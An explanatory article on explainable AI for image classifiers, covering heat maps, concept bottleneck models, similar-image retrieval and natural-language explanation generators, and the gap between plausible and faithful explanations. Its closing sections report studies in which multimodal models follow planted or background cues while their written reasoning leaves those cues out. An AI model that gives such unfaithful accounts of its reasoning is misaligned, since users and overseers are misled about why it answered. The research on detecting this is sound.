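# Do natural-language explanations make image classifiers more interpretable to their users?

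## What can a user be shown about an image classifier's prediction?

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns one or more labels to an image, usually with a confidence score. Bird-watchers use classifiers to identify species in photographs, and doctors use them to look for signs of disease in X-rays. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn millions of numerical settings from large numbers of labelled images. Nobody can read these settings as a chain of reasons, so a branch of research called explainable AI tries to explain each prediction. A natural-language explanation gives the reasons in one or more sentences. Other methods highlight the regions of the image that mattered, list the features that the network detected, or show similar images.

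An explanation may please users, teach them how the classifier works, or help them decide when to follow the classifier and when to overrule it. An explanation that does one of these may not do the others.

Suppose a walker photographs a water bird with a white neck, and a classifier answers *Western Grebe, 86%*. The walker does not know grebes and has to accept or reject the answer. Next to it the screen could show any of the following:

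- a saliency map, which is the same photograph with a red patch over the bird's head and neck that fades to blue towards the edges;
- concept labels, each with a score: white neck 0.9, yellow beak 0.8, red eye 0.9;
- five other photographs, all labelled Western Grebe;
- a sentence to the effect that this is a Western Grebe because it has a long white neck, a pointed yellow beak and a red eye.

The sentence follows an example in *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016), which introduced an early system for explaining bird classifications in words. The numbers are illustrative.

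### From a photograph to a label

A neural network for images usually works in two stages. In the first stage, a stack of convolutional layers slides small filters across the picture. Each filter responds to a pattern, such as an edge or a colour in the early layers and something closer to an eye or a wing in the late ones, and its responses form a coarse grid called a feature map. In the second stage, the network condenses the feature maps into a list of numbers, called features, and uses them to compute a raw score for every label. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, used a chest X-ray classifier of this type to test explanations on doctors and medical students. Its first stage produces 1,024 feature maps of 7 by 7 cells, and its second stage pools them to score several possible findings at once.

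A photographed bird belongs to only one species, so a bird classifier converts its raw scores into shares that add up to 100%. It usually does this with the softmax function, which gives label *c* with raw score $y^c$ the share $e^{y^c} / \sum_j e^{y^j}$. The walker's 86% is such a share. It measures how far the score for Western Grebe is above the scores for the other species, but doesn't explain why that score is higher. Some users still want to see it. For *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds, and eight asked for a display of the app's confidence before the interviewers had shown them any explanation.

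Birds appear often in this research because many explanation methods were first tested on CUB-200-2011, a public collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species.

### Heat maps

Heat maps are the most common explanations that mark parts of an image, according to *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025). *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced one of the most widely used methods for drawing them. The method uses the last convolutional layer, where the filters respond to fairly abstract patterns and the grid still preserves where those patterns are in the image.

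Write $A^k$ for the *k*-th feature map and $y^c$ for the raw score of label *c*. Grad-CAM first computes, for each cell of the map, how much the score would change if the value in that cell grew slightly. This quantity is the gradient. The method then averages the gradients over all *Z* cells of the map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Each feature map now has a single weight for the label in question. The second step multiplies every map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and replaces negative sums with zero, an operation that goes by the name ReLU:

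$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

In an example with only two feature maps, one responds to red spots and has weight 2 for Western Grebe, and the other responds to hooked beaks and has weight −1. A cell where the first map is 0.6 and the second is 0.1 gets a heat of 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.1 = 1.1. A cell with values of 0.1 and 0.5 has a weighted sum of −0.3, which ReLU turns into zero.

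Selvaraju and colleagues remove the negative values because cells with such values probably belong to some other label, and their maps located objects less well without this step. But removing them hides anything in the picture that counted against the label "grebe" from the user. The map is also coarse. In one of the networks they used, it has 14 by 14 cells, so in a photograph 224 pixels wide each cell covers a block 16 pixels wide, which may well be larger than a grebe's eye.

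Grad-CAM produces a separate heat map for each label, so on a photograph of a cat and a dog, the "cat" map highlights the cat and the "dog" map highlights the dog. Heat maps are less useful for telling bird species apart. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) points out that they usually highlight the head or upper body whatever the species, so they look almost identical. The red patch on the walker's photograph could indicate the red eye, the beak, the white of the neck or all of these. *CRAFT* (2022) and *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) both start from the objection that a heat map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. One of the Merlin users made the same objection to a mock-up heat map: "Yes it's important, but why was it important?"

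Another Merlin user did learn something from the maps. The app had mistaken a Marsh Wren for a House Wren, and this user noticed that the mock-up map left out areas that distinguish the two species (the Marsh Wren has a white eyebrow). But this user was an experienced birder who already knew which areas the map should have highlighted, knowledge the walker lacks.

A heatmap can even highlight a part of the picture that the classifier could not use. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built a network whose labels could not depend on the lowest 54 of a picture's 224 pixel rows. They fixed the relevant connections at zero and trained the remaining ones on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The network still had the right label among its top five answers 87.0% of the time. They then gave it 100 composite pictures, each with one animal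 in the bottom strip and another of the same kind above it, and another 100 AI-generated pictures with a similar layout. Grad-CAM highlighted the bottom strip in both sets, and the strip accounted on average for about 22% of the map's magnitude.

Grad-CAM makes this error because it gives each feature map a single weight. If a filter responds to fur at the top and bottom of the picture, but the network uses only the top, the averaged gradient can still be positive, and Grad-CAM applies it to the whole grid. Draelos and Carin (2020) described this fault in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* and proposed HiResCAM, which multiplies each cell by its own gradient. In the 2024 experiment, HiResCAM kept the blind strip dark, but it blanked out 61% of the picture when only 24% was invisible to the network. Ordinary classifiers can draw on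 the whole picture, so the 22% figure does not apply to them. But the experiment shows that a Grad-CAM highlight does not prove the network used that part of the picture.

### Concepts

A concept label names the evidence for a prediction. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that first scores the image on a fixed set of attributes, then computes the class label from those scores alone. The prediction therefore depends on the listed attributes, whereas a list produced by a separate program would have no bearing on how the classifier reached its answer. For CUB, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues used 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and made the second step a single linear layer, so each species' score is a weighted sum of the attribute scores.

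The example below shows how a model might classify the walker's photograph, using three concepts, two species and made-up weights. The Laysan Albatross is a seabird that also has a white neck.

| Concept | Concept score | Weight for Western Grebe | Weight for Laysan Albatross |
|---|---|---|---|
| White neck | 0.9 | 1 | 2 |
| Yellow beak | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Red eye | 0.9 | 2 | −1 |
| **Class score** | | **3.5** | **1.7** |

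The grebe's score is 0.9 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.5, the albatross's is 1.8 + 0.8 − 0.9 = 1.7, and softmax converts these scores to probabilities of 86% and 14%. The red eye puts the grebe ahead. The white neck alone favours the albatross, and the yellow beak makes no difference despite its high score, because it has the same weight for both birds. A user who sees the concept scores without the weights cannot tell any of this. But showing the weights can confuse users. One Merlin user said of a mock-up that included them, "I have no idea what any of the numbers mean."

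If the bird's eye is in shadow, the first step might score "red eye" at only 0.1. The grebe's score then falls to 1.9, the albatross's rises to 2.5, and the user sees *Laysan Albatross, 65%*. A user who can make out the red eye can set the "red eye" score to 1. The model then recomputes the scores as 3.7 for the grebe and 1.6 for the albatross, and the prediction becomes *Western Grebe, 89%*. A heat map doesn't allow this kind of correction, because editing it has no effect on the classifier.

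Koh and colleagues tested corrections of this kind with simulated users, who took the true values from the dataset. On birds, accuracy rose substantially only after several groups of attributes were corrected. On knee X-rays, where the model grades arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The researchers call the bird results optimistic because a real bird-watcher will sometimes get an attribute wrong.

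Early bottleneck models were somewhat less accurate than ordinary networks. The best version on CUB misclassified 19.9% of the photographs, against 17.5% for the ordinary network, and the versions that learned the two steps separately misclassified about 24%. Recent work has closed this gap without using hand-labelled concepts. In *Concepts from Representations*, Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) start from a trained image network, extract recurring patterns from its features, and have a multimodal model (a language model that also takes images as input) name them. They then approximate each image as a weighted sum of a few named concepts, discard whatever the sum doesn't capture, and train a linear layer on the sum. This gave 84.8% accuracy on CUB, about the same as the 84.5% from an opaque classifier on the same network.

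It is harder to tell whether a score labelled "red eye" has anything to do with the eye. Koh and colleagues cleaned up their training data by majority vote, giving every photograph of a species the same concept labels. Training on these labels rewards a network for predicting a red eye on every grebe, even when the eye is hidden. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that the species-wide labels match what annotators saw in the individual photograph for only about 82% of image–concept pairs. A classifier given only the annotators' labels identified 37.5% of the birds correctly, while concept models commonly exceed 70%. The annotations are noisy, so 37.5% is not a strict ceiling, but the gap suggests that concept models also use information other than the concepts visible in the photograph.

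Some of the information behind a concept's score comes from the wrong part of the bird. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part that a concept names, using a popular variant that passes on a longer internal description of each concept along with its score. The score fell by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, about twice as much as when they blurred a random patch, while the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. In a second model, restricted to small image patches, concepts of the body, wing and tail mostly drew on the head. Correcting the prediction for the shadowed grebe may therefore be less straightforward than the arithmetic above suggests. A real model could keep "red eye" high because the neck already indicated the species, and a user's correction would then change a number that never described the eye. Saralajew and colleagues tested whether scores depend on the named body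 part, which such corrections require, but they did not test corrections.

### Similar images and sentences

Retrieval shows the user similar photographs and doesn't require names for visual features. The program compares the features of the new photograph with those of labelled photographs, typically the ones used in training, and displays the closest. In a study in *PCNN* (2023), participants saw a bird with five such neighbours and accepted or rejected the predicted species. The neighbours all came from that species in one condition and from several high-ranked species in the other. The second arrangement lets a user compare the bird with other likely species.

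Some classifiers choose a label by comparing the image with its nearest neighbours, so the neighbours are the real basis of the answer. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) uses classifiers of this type. For an ordinary network, a search finds the pictures after the prediction, and one Merlin user with a background in AI said this felt like "cheating interpretability" unless the app really did group similar photographs. In both cases the user has to work out what the pictures have in common. Five pictures of Western Grebes, for example, share a red eye, a long neck, a way of sitting low in the water and, quite possibly, a similar background.

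The sentence leaves the user much less to work out than the heat map or the concept list. "Red eye" gives both a property and its place on the bird, whereas the heat map gives only the place and the concept list often gives a name without tying it to a part of the picture. Hendricks and colleagues also required their sentences to mention features that distinguish the species, since a description such as "a large bird with a white neck and a black back" would also fit the albatross. The word "because" connects these features to the prediction, a connection that users miss in the other forms.

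Users can easily overlook what the sentence omits. It gives no weights, so the beak and the eye appear equally important, and it doesn't mention the water or anything that counted against the grebe. A grammatical sentence with three good reasons reads like a full account, whereas a blurry heat map looks incomplete and a list of numbers raises questions. In the systems of Hendricks and colleagues and of Kayser and colleagues, the text generator receives the predicted label as an input, so it writes the explanation after the decision and fits it to that label, whether or not the label is correct.

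### True, convincing and faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties of explanations that researchers had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its prediction. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. They wrote about language-processing systems, but researchers have since applied the distinction to work on images. Kayser and colleagues add a third property, explanation correctness, which is how far the statements in an explanation are true of the image and the subject matter. In their study, three radiologists rated correctness from 1 to 7, which required medical knowledge but no knowledge of the network.

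An experiment by Koh and colleagues supplies a classifier for which the three come apart. They cut the birds out of the CUB photographs and pasted each species onto its own kind of background, so that one species might always appear on a forest path. For the test they shuffled the backgrounds. An ordinary network then misclassified 62.7% of the birds, having learned to go by the scenery. (Concept bottleneck models did better, at about 48%, which is still poor.)

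The walker's classifier might have picked up a similar habit and answer *Western Grebe* for almost any pale-necked bird on open water. The sentence about the neck, the beak and the red eye would then be correct and plausible but unfaithful, because the eye played no part in the prediction. If someone pasted the same bird into a photo of a coffee shop, the prediction might change even though the sentence would still be true. A faithful explanation would be that the bird is on open water. A birder would find that unconvincing, but it would be much more useful to the walker, who would know that the classifier may get the next grebe wrong if it is on a beach.

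An explanation can also be accurate when the prediction is not. If the classifier labels the shadowed grebe an albatross, both claims in the explanation "because it has a white neck and a yellow beak" are true, but they support a wrong answer. A correct prediction can also come with a false reason, such as a blue eye.

Nobody can detect unfaithfulness by reading the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need one. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, but their results can vary with the task and the model, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which studies language models. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful and would rather measure degrees of faithfulness. They see no guarantee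 of faithfulness in sentences from a text generator that learned from human-written explanations, because the training aims at plausibility. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) warns that in tasks combining images and text, too, an explanation that is plausible and objectively correct may still describe reasoning the model did not follow.

Hendricks and colleagues would not have counted this as a failure, because they set out to produce "justification" explanations, which describe how the visible evidence fits the output, rather than "introspection" explanations, which describe how the network arrived at it. They chose justification because non-experts might find it more useful. That aim is defensible, but the walker who reads "because" cannot tell which kind of explanation is on the screen.

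### Accepting and rejecting advice

The walker treats the label as advice and either accepts or rejects it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on how people use advice from AI, distinguishes this observable behaviour, called reliance, from trust, which is an attitude. Someone may distrust a system and still follow it because they have nothing better.

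Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, as the walker does by letting *Laysan Albatross* stand. Under-reliance is rejecting right advice, such as turning down a correct *Western Grebe* because the heat map also highlights the water. Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, and Raees and Papangelis stress that this requires the ability to tell the two apart. An explanation that made every prediction more convincing would reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance. A user's high score is weak evidence of appropriate reliance on its own, because a person who accepts every prediction from a classifier that is right nine times in ten will also be right nine times in ten, while over-relying on every mistake.

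## How is an explanation in words produced?

Several kinds of program could have written the walker's sentence about the grebe's neck, beak and eye. What such a sentence can reveal about the classifier depends on when the program wrote it and what information the program had. If the program wrote it after the classifier made its prediction, the reasons in the sentence cannot have contributed to that prediction. A program that received only the photograph and the label had no information about how the classifier got from one to the other.

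### Rewarding sentences that identify the species

The bird system of Hendricks and colleagues extends image captioning. A captioning program computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary from the image features and the words so far, draws a word from them, and repeats until it draws an end-of-sentence marker. Hendricks and colleagues used two stacked LSTMs, a type of neural network for sequences, and added the predicted species as an input. The image features were the 8,192 numbers in the second-to-last layer of a bird classifier. The generator starts after the classifier has chosen a label. It has the classifier's features but not the weights that turn them into a score for each species.

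For comparison, the researchers trained a captioning program that received only the image and a "definition" program that received only the species. The three programs described a Bronzed Cowbird as follows:

| Program | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Caption | image | nearly all black with a short pointy bill |
| Definition | species | black with blue on its wings and a long pointy beak |
| Explanation | image and species | a black bird with a red eye and a pointy black beak |

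The caption would fit many black birds. The definition is the same for every photograph of the species, so it can be wrong about a particular bird. For example, the definition of a Downy Woodpecker included a red spot on the head, but the program attached it to a photograph of a woodpecker without one. An explanation should distinguish the species from others and be true of the bird in the photograph.

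The training sentences did not all do this. Another group had collected five descriptions of each CUB photograph, and a description such as "a white bird with grey wings" fits several species. Hendricks and colleagues therefore trained the generator on two goals at once. The relevance loss makes it imitate the human descriptions:

$$L_R = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\log p(w_{t+1}\mid w_{0:t}, I, C)$$

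Here *N* is the number of training examples in a batch, the *w* are the words of a human description, *I* is the image and *C* the species. The loss is small when the generator gives a high probability to each word that the person actually wrote next. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, which minimising it requires.)

The discriminative loss uses a separate network that guesses the species from a sentence alone. A generated sentence $\tilde w$ earns a reward equal to the probability that this network assigns to the true species, $R_D(\tilde w) = p(C \mid \tilde w)$. The guessing network was right about only 22% of unseen human descriptions, but with 200 species that is far above chance. Training minimises the combination

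$$L_R - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde w \sim p(w \mid I, C)}\big[R_D(\tilde w)\big]$$

where λ sets how much the reward counts.

The reward applies to whole sentences, because "black" and "red eye" each fit many birds and only together narrow the choice. This creates a technical problem. Neural networks learn through tiny changes to their weights, but a tiny change makes the word "red" slightly more probable without altering the sentence that the generator has already drawn. The reward of that sentence therefore has no usable gradient. The average reward over all possible sentences does have one, since it depends on their probabilities, which change smoothly. A method from reinforcement learning called REINFORCE computes it with the identity

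$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}\big[R_D(\tilde w)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[R_D(\tilde w)\, \nabla \log p(\tilde w)\big]$$

which follows from $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$. In practice, the program draws a sentence, computes its reward, and adjusts the weights to make the sentence more probable in proportion to that reward. If "a white bird with grey wings" earns 0.05 and "a bird with a white neck and a red eye" earns 0.6, the sentence with the red eye counts twelve times as much in the update.

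Two experienced bird-watchers ranked the sentences from five versions of the system on 91 photographs. The full version had the best average rank, 2.78, compared with 2.92 for the definitions and 3.11 for the captions. Random ranking would give an average of 3, so the advantage was small.

The label strongly influenced the wording. When the researchers gave the generator a photograph of a Cliff Swallow with the label Painted Bunting, a very colourful species, it produced a sentence about a red belly and a blue head, though neither colour was in the picture.

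### Checking each phrase against the photograph

A sentence can go wrong in this way even when the label is right, if a typical feature of the species is missing from the photograph. *Grounding Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2018) added a check for this. The system draws 100 candidate sentences from the 2016 generator and cuts each into phrases such as "red beak". A second model, trained on ordinary photographs with labelled regions, finds the part of the image that best matches each phrase and scores the match.

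These scores are hard to compare. A belly has a vaguer outline than an eye, so a correct "yellow belly" may score much lower than a correct "yellow eye". The researchers therefore trained another network, the phrase-critic, to turn the phrases, regions and scores into one relevance score for the whole sentence. For each image they made ten false sentences by swapping attributes, so that a "red head" might become a "black head". The training loss for a true sentence with score $S^p$ and a false one with score $S^n$ is

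$$\max(0,\; S^n - S^p + 1)$$

which reaches zero only when the true sentence leads by at least one point. To choose an explanation, the system discards candidates that the generator considers too improbable as English and takes the one with the highest relevance. Without the fluency filter, a sentence that listed the same long neck twice could win.

Crowd workers then checked the phrases on 2,000 photographs. Every phrase was correct in about 60% of the sentences that the phrase-critic chose, compared with about 52% of the sentences chosen by fluency alone. The system still made some errors, such as describing a black-beaked bird that was holding a red fruit as having a red beak.

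The phrase-critic can also supply a reason against another label. For a photograph of a Crested Auklet, it found a feature typical of the Red Faced Cormorant that matched the image badly. The resulting explanation was that the bird was not a cormorant because it lacked a long flat bill. The walker might find this useful when two species look alike. But the check compares words with the photograph after the prediction and doesn't use the classifier, so it can make an explanation more correct about the bird without making it more faithful to how the classifier chose the label.

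### Learning from radiologists' reports

The CUB sentences describe birds, whereas radiologists routinely write down why they suspect a disease. Kayser, Emde and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathologies in Natural Language*, extracted these reasons from 227,827 chest X-ray reports. They searched for phrases like "compatible with" and "worrisome for", used a program to tag the findings in each sentence, and applied twelve rules to separate the diagnosis from its evidence. One rule treats consolidation (lung tissue that has filled with fluid or other material) as evidence for pneumonia. This produced 38,003 explanations. Of the 100 that were checked, 92 linked the evidence and the diagnosis correctly.

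The generator receives the image features, the classifier's predictions for ten findings (each negative, uncertain or positive) and the name of the diagnosis to explain. It writes one sentence for each diagnosis the classifier labels positive or uncertain. A clinician rated sentences for 50 X-rays from 1 to 5 without knowing where they came from. The best of three generators averaged 2.90. The radiologists' sentences averaged only 3.20, partly because some referred to changes since an earlier scan. Kayser and colleagues used a generator of this kind in their chest X-ray study with doctors and medical students.

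Jacovi and Goldberg warned that training on human explanations optimizes for plausibility. This is especially problematic when the classifier is wrong, because no radiologist has written an explanation supporting the mistake.

Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira (2026), in *WeNLEX*, tried to tie the sentence to the classifier. Their generator has the same three inputs and also works after the prediction, but its training includes a return trip:

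1. The generator produces a numerical code for a sentence, which a decoder can turn into words.
2. Another network turns the code into an artificial X-ray.
3. The classifier processes the artificial X-ray.
4. Training penalises the system if the classifier's features differ from those for the original X-ray, or if the diagnosis changes.

To keep the sentences readable, training also pulls their codes towards those of expert explanations, and five explanations per diagnosis were enough. Replacing these with versions that GPT-4o had rewritten for lay people produced a generator that writes for patients. The classifier's AUC, a measure of accuracy on which 50 is chance, rose from 65.1 to 67.3 when it was trained together with the generator.

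Generating the artificial X-ray imposes a real constraint, but the X-ray comes from the code and not from the printed words, so the code could carry information about the classifier that a reader never sees. *CAuSE* (2025) describes a related approach for classifiers that take text and images together. Its language model receives the frozen classifier's internal representation, and a copy of the classifier's final layers has to recover the predicted label from the explanation.

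### Prompting a general-purpose model

Large language models can write explanations without special training. The simplest way is to give them another classifier's answer. In *Ensemble Deep Learning and LLM-Assisted Reporting for Automated Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2025), several networks classify a photograph of a skin lesion, and the language model LLaMA-3 70B then writes a report. It receives the name of the disease, the confidence score and whether the networks agreed. It is prompted for an overview of "lesion characteristics visible in the image" but does not receive the image, so the overview can only be a definition, like the sentence about the red spot on every Downy Woodpecker.

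A multimodal model can receive the photograph along with the label, so it may be able to leave out features that the photograph doesn't show. It still has no access to the classifier, and it can justify a wrong label with features that are present, such as the grebe's white neck for *Laysan Albatross*.

A multimodal model can also do the classifying itself. The order of the label and explanation then matters, because these models generate text piece by piece, and each piece depends on what came before. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025), which studies questions about images rather than plain classification, distinguishes a rationale, which comes before the answer, from a justification, which comes after it. If a model writes "long white neck, red eye" before "Western Grebe", those words can affect the label, but they can't if the label comes first. The study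 mostly put the answer first, with one prompt for the answer and another for the explanation. This is also the usual order in systems built to explain images. Of the ten that Rio-Torto and colleagues sorted this way, nine predict first.

When a model generates the explanation before the label, the explanation can influence the label, but it may not, since the model may still derive the label from the image alone. In either order, one network produces both the label and the explanation, but nothing ensures that the explanation matches what happened inside the network.

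Requiring an explanation could also make the predictions worse. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four multimodal models. Each model received one or five example images per class, with two to four classes, and then classified a new image, giving either a label alone or a label and an explanation in the same response. Average accuracy fell from 93.8% with labels alone to 90.1% when the models had to write their reasons as formal logic.

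With a short explanation in plain language, the four models still averaged about 93.6%, so the results for ordinary sentences don't show the general drop that the paper's title suggests. Most of the drop under formal logic came from one model, Qwen3 VL 8B (about 8 billion parameters), which fell from 95.1% to 83.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost less than one percentage point.

### Putting the network's own features into words

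Other methods start from the classifier's internal computation and use a language model only for the wording. Kůr, Bajger and colleagues (2025), in *LLEXICORP*, apply this to VGG16, a standard convolutional network. Once the network has made its prediction, a technique called concept relevance propagation traces the score backwards and finds the five filters that contributed most. It also produces a heat map for each filter and a set of other pictures in which the same filter was important. GPT-4o then receives three kinds of prompt:

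1. Name what these other pictures have in common.
2. Given the original image, the heat map and the filter's relevance, explain how the named pattern appears in the image and how it relates to the label.
3. Summarise the five explanations, without seeing any pictures, and add nothing new.

When VGG16 classified a lizard as an American chameleon, the summary attributed 41% of the relevance to "lizards", 21% each to elongated shapes and green leaves, 9% to scaly texture and 8% to "circular holes or openings", which it matched to the lizard's eye. A generator trained on human descriptions of animals would tend to omit a reason like the leaves. The percentages add up to 100, so they are shares among these five filters and don't show how much the rest of the layer contributed.

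The wording is less reliable than the relevance scores. For a picture classified as a cheeseburger, one of the important filters generally responds to matchsticks and other parallel wooden sticks. The heat map highlighted some French fries, and GPT-4o explained that fries often accompany cheeseburgers. This is plausible, but the filter may respond to parallel sticks of any kind. In a questionnaire with 21 volunteers, 75% of the answers rated the summaries helpful for understanding the prediction, but only 33% rated them more helpful than the separate descriptions of the filters. These answers measure what users like, since the volunteers did not have to predict or correct anything.

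When a language model names a filter based on the pictures that activate it, the name can be wrong because those pictures may share several things. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) uses a blank white image instead. The method feeds this image to the vision part of a multimodal model, switches on one internal feature, and has the language part describe what the image shows. This gives a general name for the feature, but a separate step would be needed to establish whether the feature mattered for a given prediction.

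Several recent methods look for words that fit the evidence behind a single prediction. *TextCAM* (2025) adds visual attributes to the region that a heat map highlights. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) generates an artificial picture of the features that drove the decision and then finds a matching phrase, such as "whisker spots" for a cat. The same team's *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) proposes a more direct method, FaithTrace, which tests how strongly each candidate phrase would move the classifier's score.

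FaithTrace relies on CLIP, a model that represents images and texts as lists of numbers in a common space, so that a picture lies close to a fitting description. A simple linear map, with learned values *W* and *b*, translates the classifier's features *z* into this space. For a candidate phrase *t*, the method computes the direction in which the features would have to change for the image to match the phrase better, and then how fast the raw score $g_c$ of the predicted label rises in that direction:

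$$v_t = \frac{\partial\, s(Wz + b,\, t)}{\partial z}, \qquad \text{influence}(t) = \nabla_z\, g_c(z)^{\top} \frac{v_t}{\lVert v_t \rVert}$$

Here *s* is the similarity between the image and the phrase in CLIP's space. Suppose the walker's classifier had only two features, and the gradient of the grebe's score was (2, −1). If the direction for "red eye" is (0.8, 0.6), its influence is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0. If the direction for "open water" is (0.6, −0.8), its influence is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0. FaithTrace would then output "open water".

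Some of the explanations in the paper's examples also mention the background. For a goldfish, FaithTrace selected "glass aquarium". For a jay that the classifier had mistaken for a Little Blue Heron, it selected "wetland habitat", and most of the heron photographs in the training data show wetlands. Two earlier methods produced phrases such as "bird in motion", which would fit almost any bird.

FaithTrace works after the prediction and has access to the classifier's features and gradients, but it can only choose from a list of candidate phrases. For each prediction, a language model generates 100 phrases from the label alone, and a multimodal model generates another 30 from the image and the label. If the real reason is not among them, the method cannot find it. The influence score also measures what would raise the classifier's score, which is not necessarily something in the photograph,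 so "red eye" could rank high for a grebe whose eye is in shadow. The candidates for a bee-eater included a "distinctive chirping sound". FaithTrace ranked "iridescent green plumage" higher, but the two earlier methods chose phrases like the one about chirping.

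## Does the explanation state what the classifier actually used?

If the generator wrote the explanation to fit the label "grebe", a user learns nothing about the classifier from it, even if they understand the description of the bird's neck, beak and red eye and can find all three in the photograph. They still wouldn't know, for example, whether the classifier would recognise a grebe with its eye closed.

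Researchers test this by changing the image or the written reasoning and observing whether the prediction and the explanation change too, because an explanation's wording can't show what the classifier actually used. Most recent experiments use multimodal models that answer questions about images, which is a broader task than classification.

### Editing the feature that the sentence names

If the classifier relied on the red eye, painting the eye brown should lower the grebe's score. If the score stays at 86%, either the classifier didn't use the eye or the neck and beak were enough without it.

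Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, automated this test for question answering:

1. The multimodal model answers a question about a picture and then explains its answer.
2. A language model lists the visual features that the explanation cites.
3. An image editor changes one of them.
4. A program compares the two pictures and rejects the edit unless more than 10% of the pixels changed in the target region and fewer than 30% changed elsewhere.
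5. The multimodal model answers and explains again, and a language model judges whether the new answer and the new explanation fit the edited picture.

An edit scores 1 if the model's answer and explanation both fit the edited image, and 0 otherwise. In one example, the model had identified a racket, and its explanation cited the strings. The editor replaced the strings with a solid surface like a paddle's, but the model gave the same answer and its explanation still cited the strings.

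Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest of six models, averaging 0.60 on 300 questions about everyday scenes, driving and spatial relations. The others scored between 0.44 and 0.57. The answers generally fitted the edited picture more often than the explanations did. Two people also judged 100 of the edits. They agreed on 88, and the automatic judge matched them on 83 of those 88. The exact scores depend on the judge, though. Gemini's score fell to 0.54 when GPT-5.2 replaced Qwen3-235B.

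A model can reasonably keep its answer after the picture is edited. A car without headlights is still recognisable by its tyres and windscreen, so the judge accepts the same answer if the edited picture still supports it. This makes the test fairer, but the judge then compares the text with the picture, not with the model's computation. A model that recognised the racket from a tennis court in the background could pass, as long as it stopped mentioning strings once they were gone. Ding and colleagues therefore count a failure as evidence of unfaithfulness, but they conclude from a pass only that no unfaithfulness was detected. Even a failure is ambiguous, because the model may have used the strings in the first picture and then misread the edited one.

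If a separate program generates the text, the last step would test both that program and the classifier. The grebe's new score would indicate whether the classifier depends on the eye, but the new sentence would only indicate whether the text generator had detected the brown paint.

### Looking for a known cue in the explanation

Editing tests only the features that the explanation mentions, so it cannot reveal a reason that the explanation leaves out. Researchers can instead start with a cue they know affects the prediction, either because they planted it or because it occurs throughout the data, and check whether the explanation mentions it.

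Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) tested this on two image classification tasks in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. In the first, twelve multimodal models sorted pictures of birds into water birds and land birds, and some of the pictures had a mismatched background. OpenAI's o4-mini was right on 96% of the pictures with a matching background and 85% of the others, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 96% to 64%. GPT-4.1 then judged whether the models' written reasoning cited the background as a reason. It did in 41% to 94% of cases, depending on the model.

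The second task was to decide whether a celebrity in a photograph was blond. Blond hair is more common among women than men in this collection. The model o4-mini was right on 93% of the pictures that fit this pattern and 86% of those that didn't. Eleven of the twelve models never gave gender as a reason, and the twelfth did so in 1% of cases.

Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models name a cue when it seems reasonable to rely on, as water behind a bird does but gender does not for hair colour. If they are right, the explanations leave out the reasons users most need to know. But the hair result is weaker than it looks. The two groups contain different photographs, so the gap shows an average effect and not what happened in any one picture. With a gap of seven points, most answers probably did depend on the hair, and an explanation that didn't mention gender would usually have been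 accurate. Still, if gender caused the gap, accurate explanations would have mentioned it at least occasionally.

The same researchers also planted cues in questions about which of two objects was closer to the camera. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason named the cues far more often than other models, but they too named cues in the image less often than cues in the text. They hardly ever mentioned a thicker box drawn around one object, even when it changed their answer.

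A rise in such mentions is not always progress, as Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond What They Say*. They had Qwen2.5-VL-7B name the colour of a polygon in 50 scenes that it had answered correctly without any cue. They then added marks to the images that pointed to a wrong answer, and later added a text hint for the same wrong answer as well.

| Cues shown | Wrong answers that followed the cue | Of these, with no cue mentioned |
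|---|---|---|
| Marks on the image | 44 of 50 | 40 |
| Marks and text hint | 49 of 50 | 6 |

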